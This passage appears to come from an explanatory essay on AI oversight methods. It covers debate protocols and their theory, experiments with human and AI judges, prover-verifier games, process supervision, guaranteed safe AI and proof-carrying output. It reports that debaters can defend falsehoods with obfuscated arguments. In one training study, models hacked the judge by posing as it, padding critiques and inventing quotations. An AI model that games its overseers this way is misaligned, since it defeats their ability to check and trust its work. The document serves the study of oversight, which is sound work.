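This is as close to an exact check as the earlier examples and takes a tiny fraction of the computing, but at least one honest party must do the whole computation and dispute any wrong result. If both bookkeepers make the same mistake, the judge sees no dispute and accepts a wrong total.

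The judge can read even less if one party writes out every step and the other points to a faulty one. For a computation with 1,024 elementary operations, the judge reads 13 bits, ten to identify the disputed operation and three for its claimed result and two inputs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that any problem this kind of debate can settle efficiently can be settled with a judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. Their proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

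### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a similar contest to train AI systems. In *debate*, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how an AI system may reach an answer by a short route when a version that a person could follow would be far too long to write out. The debaters would therefore explore only the parts of the long version they disagreed about.

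*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI traces the function's steps, and the opponent disputes a single call to a software library. The AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

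Finding the faulty step in an ordinary argument can be much harder than in bookkeeping, because there is no running total to compare. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 36% chance of being sound. A sceptic can therefore be right to doubt the conclusion without being able to name a bad step. If there is a single bad step, a judge who checks a dozen steps at random will miss it about 99% of the time.

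In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could exploit this when people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After many of these steps, the debater has enough plausible false claims to defend almost anything, and neither side knows which claims are false. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

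Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has smaller factors, but no known practical method can find them. A debater who denies that it has any can split the denial into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could keep halving the range until they found a factor. Guessing has almost no chance of working, because the opponent would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row. The judge could check the last step, but the honest debater can't find it.

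Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could see that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. They couldn't find a similar way to tell honest arguments about physics from dishonest ones, because the honest ones were also long and a single error could easily overturn them. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive several mistakes.

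### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

The 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues relieves the honest debater of having to find the flaw. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
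4. She breaks that sub-claim down in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. She gains points if they show that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgment settles the last small claim.

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten sub-claims to be true, and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob rejects the conclusion because he says exactly one sub-claim is false, and he rates each as 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim to challenge, and Bob's estimate for it is only 10 points too low. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. She gains very little, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

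An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The protocol rejects some true conclusions because the only practical arguments for them are unstable. Mathematical proofs are extremely unstable, since one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof, but they already have an exact checker. Stability is a reasonable requirement for scientific or legal claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

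Bob's task can still take a lot of computation. The proof allows him an amount that includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. For ten sub-claims that factor is already more than a billion, so Alice has to split her argument into a few pieces at a time. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and three researchers found and fixed the error. The corrected paper is dated July 2026.

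*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. Bob either shows that Alice's conclusion depends too delicately on her sub-claims, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim to pursue. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding an error. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rule forbids such a narrow margin.

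If each paper's support depends on a similar majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, a false claim from Alice survives one debate with a probability of at most 63/64. The chance that it survives 293 debates is below 1%. A person makes one small judgment at the end of each debate, so 293 in total, compared with 970,299 to check the full set of evidence. But each further level multiplies the number of debates by about four, and ten levels would require several million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

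The theorem assumes the person judges the last small claim correctly, which makes debate a way to apply human judgment to a large body of evidence with less work. If people systematically misjudge individual papers, the debate will reproduce their mistakes.

### Debate with fallible judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 non-expert judges on questions about ten scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true answer and another for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words. For comparison, other judges took part in *consultancy*, in which a single copy argued for an assigned answer and the judge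 could ask questions.

Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely left them undecided would also have raised their score. With about 100 people in each condition, the difference between two final scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

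Judges were right more often when they were more confident. Across two of the debate conditions, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. An overseer could accept those and send the rest for slower review, though a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting them discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

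AI judges gained less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges on panels tended to follow the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, which suggests that a second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different system.

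Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings of models, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in false accepts, where the judge approves a wrong answer. The other two pairings showed no improvement.

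Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the critic-judge pairings that gained nothing, the judges did much less of their own checking after the critic gave its opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. More rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough.

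Neither experiment trained the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters to win on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.) The judge was a weaker model that never saw the right answers and stayed fixed during training. A single model trained to convince this judge learned to add remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

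Adding a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained with the actual answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the 2-point gain, because without the answers nobody would know when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which made subtle errors harder to explain. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution it was criticising. They think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

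These experiments tested whether an opponent helps a fallible judge decide about a whole answer. None of them narrowed a dispute step by step to a single checkable point, and the theoretical guarantees depend on that narrowing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. For example, two systems that disagree about a training programme might find that their disagreement depends on whether a survey counted part-time jobs, which a person can look up.

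### Legible answers and supervised steps

Another way to help a judge is to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover–verifier game* on school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier model scored highly, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They repeatedly retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but that prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to be correct.

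Elasky and colleagues note that this method aims for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. It also relied on known answers to train the verifier. In research judgment or policy, where nobody has such answers, a developer would have to hope that clear writing learned in mathematics carries over. The method gives readers some understanding of the reasoning, but it does not supply a missing check.

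Debate training has since stopped requiring known answers, but a clear layout alone doesn't seem to be enough. Kenton and colleagues also trained a single model to set out its solutions in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than that of the model without this format, then fell quickly. The judge was still rewarding it for being convincing.

*Process supervision* rewards each step of the reasoning instead of only the result. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. Checking the steps catches the mistake, which checking only the answer would miss, and keeps the pupil from using the same method to turn 26/63 into 2/3. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in solutions to math problems. A model trained on these ratings was better at picking out correct solutions than one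 trained only on whether the final answers were right.

Supervising steps is especially useful when the outcome takes decades to appear. An official can judge today whether an adviser used the right unemployment figures or ignored the wages of other workers. It also removes one reason to cheat, because a hidden trick that improves the final score gets no reward if no rater approves of the step. But raters will reject good steps they don't understand, which limits how far the system can go beyond them. A series of acceptable steps can also add up to a bad plan. Each calculation behind the town's cheap power schedule was correct, but the schedule was flawed because of what the question left out.

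### Guarantees about the physical world

The most ambitious proposals try to extend the formal checks used in mathematics. In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a family of approaches they called *guaranteed safe AI*. These approaches require a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't report a working system.

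The main objection is that nobody can write down a sufficiently accurate model of the physical world, let alone of society. Expressing human values in mathematics, which Miranda is optimistic about, wouldn't solve this problem, because even if people agreed on an exact definition of a good outcome, they would still have to predict which actions lead to it.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a model doesn't have to predict events as long as it allows for everything that might happen. Suppose the town's specification requires at least 40 megawatts to be available at all times, and the local station never produces less than that. The proof can cover the transmission line failing at any moment, so it doesn't need a weather forecast. A monitor can also compare the model with actual readings and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree.

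These replies work well for a machine with a few known ways to fail. But the proof about the town still assumes that the local station keeps running, and the storm that brings down the line might also flood the station. Somebody has to think of that in advance, because the monitor would detect the flood too late to prevent the blackout.

Making a model's range wide enough to cover every possible outcome works less well for predictions about society. If a model predicts only that a training programme will change unemployment by between −1 and +1 point, it is probably right, but it can't be used to prove that the programme helps. If officials narrow the range to between −1 and −0.5 points, the proof becomes easy, but all the uncertainty is now about whether that range is right, and they would need years of data to justify it.

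*Proof-carrying output* avoids much of this by checking something narrower. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, want an AI system to supply a machine-checkable proof that its answer follows from signed inputs under rules published by a named authority. Suppose a tax office charges 20% on income above 10,000 euros and a taxpayer signs a statement declaring an income of 40,000 euros. The AI system returns a tax bill of 6,000 euros with a proof, which an independent program checks. Avni and colleagues built three such cases, covering tax, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

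Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rules, the answer and the proof in a log that nobody can alter. The proof stays private until an audit. The record prevents a company from claiming after an accident that it had checked something else.

This checks compliance exactly, but Avni and colleagues say it does not cover free-form text, the truth of the inputs or the correctness of the rules. If the taxpayer omitted 5,000 euros of cash income, the proof would still pass and the tax would be 1,000 euros too low. Likewise, if a car's sensor wrongly reported an empty road, a proof that the car followed the rules for empty roads would pass. The approach suits decisions that already follow written rules, as many in administration do, but it helps little with the judgment needed to write those rules.

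Scientific claims rarely have such rules. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes that people examine how an AI system has divided up the evidence for a claim, rather than the finished claim. The proposal is meant to expose hidden assumptions through explicit criteria for completeness, and to reduce the bias of any one model by combining several decompositions. People would have to understand and judge the smaller pieces, so this approach still depends on human comprehension.

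The idea addresses the problem of the ten reassuring studies that all relied on one doubtful theory. If one decomposition listed that theory as a separate piece of evidence, a reviewer could ask for a test of it. But systems trained on much the same text may all leave it out, just as the panels of identical judges tended to agree on the same wrong answer. The proposal suggests trying the method in formal mathematics and biology. In mathematics, at least, the kernel could reveal what the decompositions had missed.
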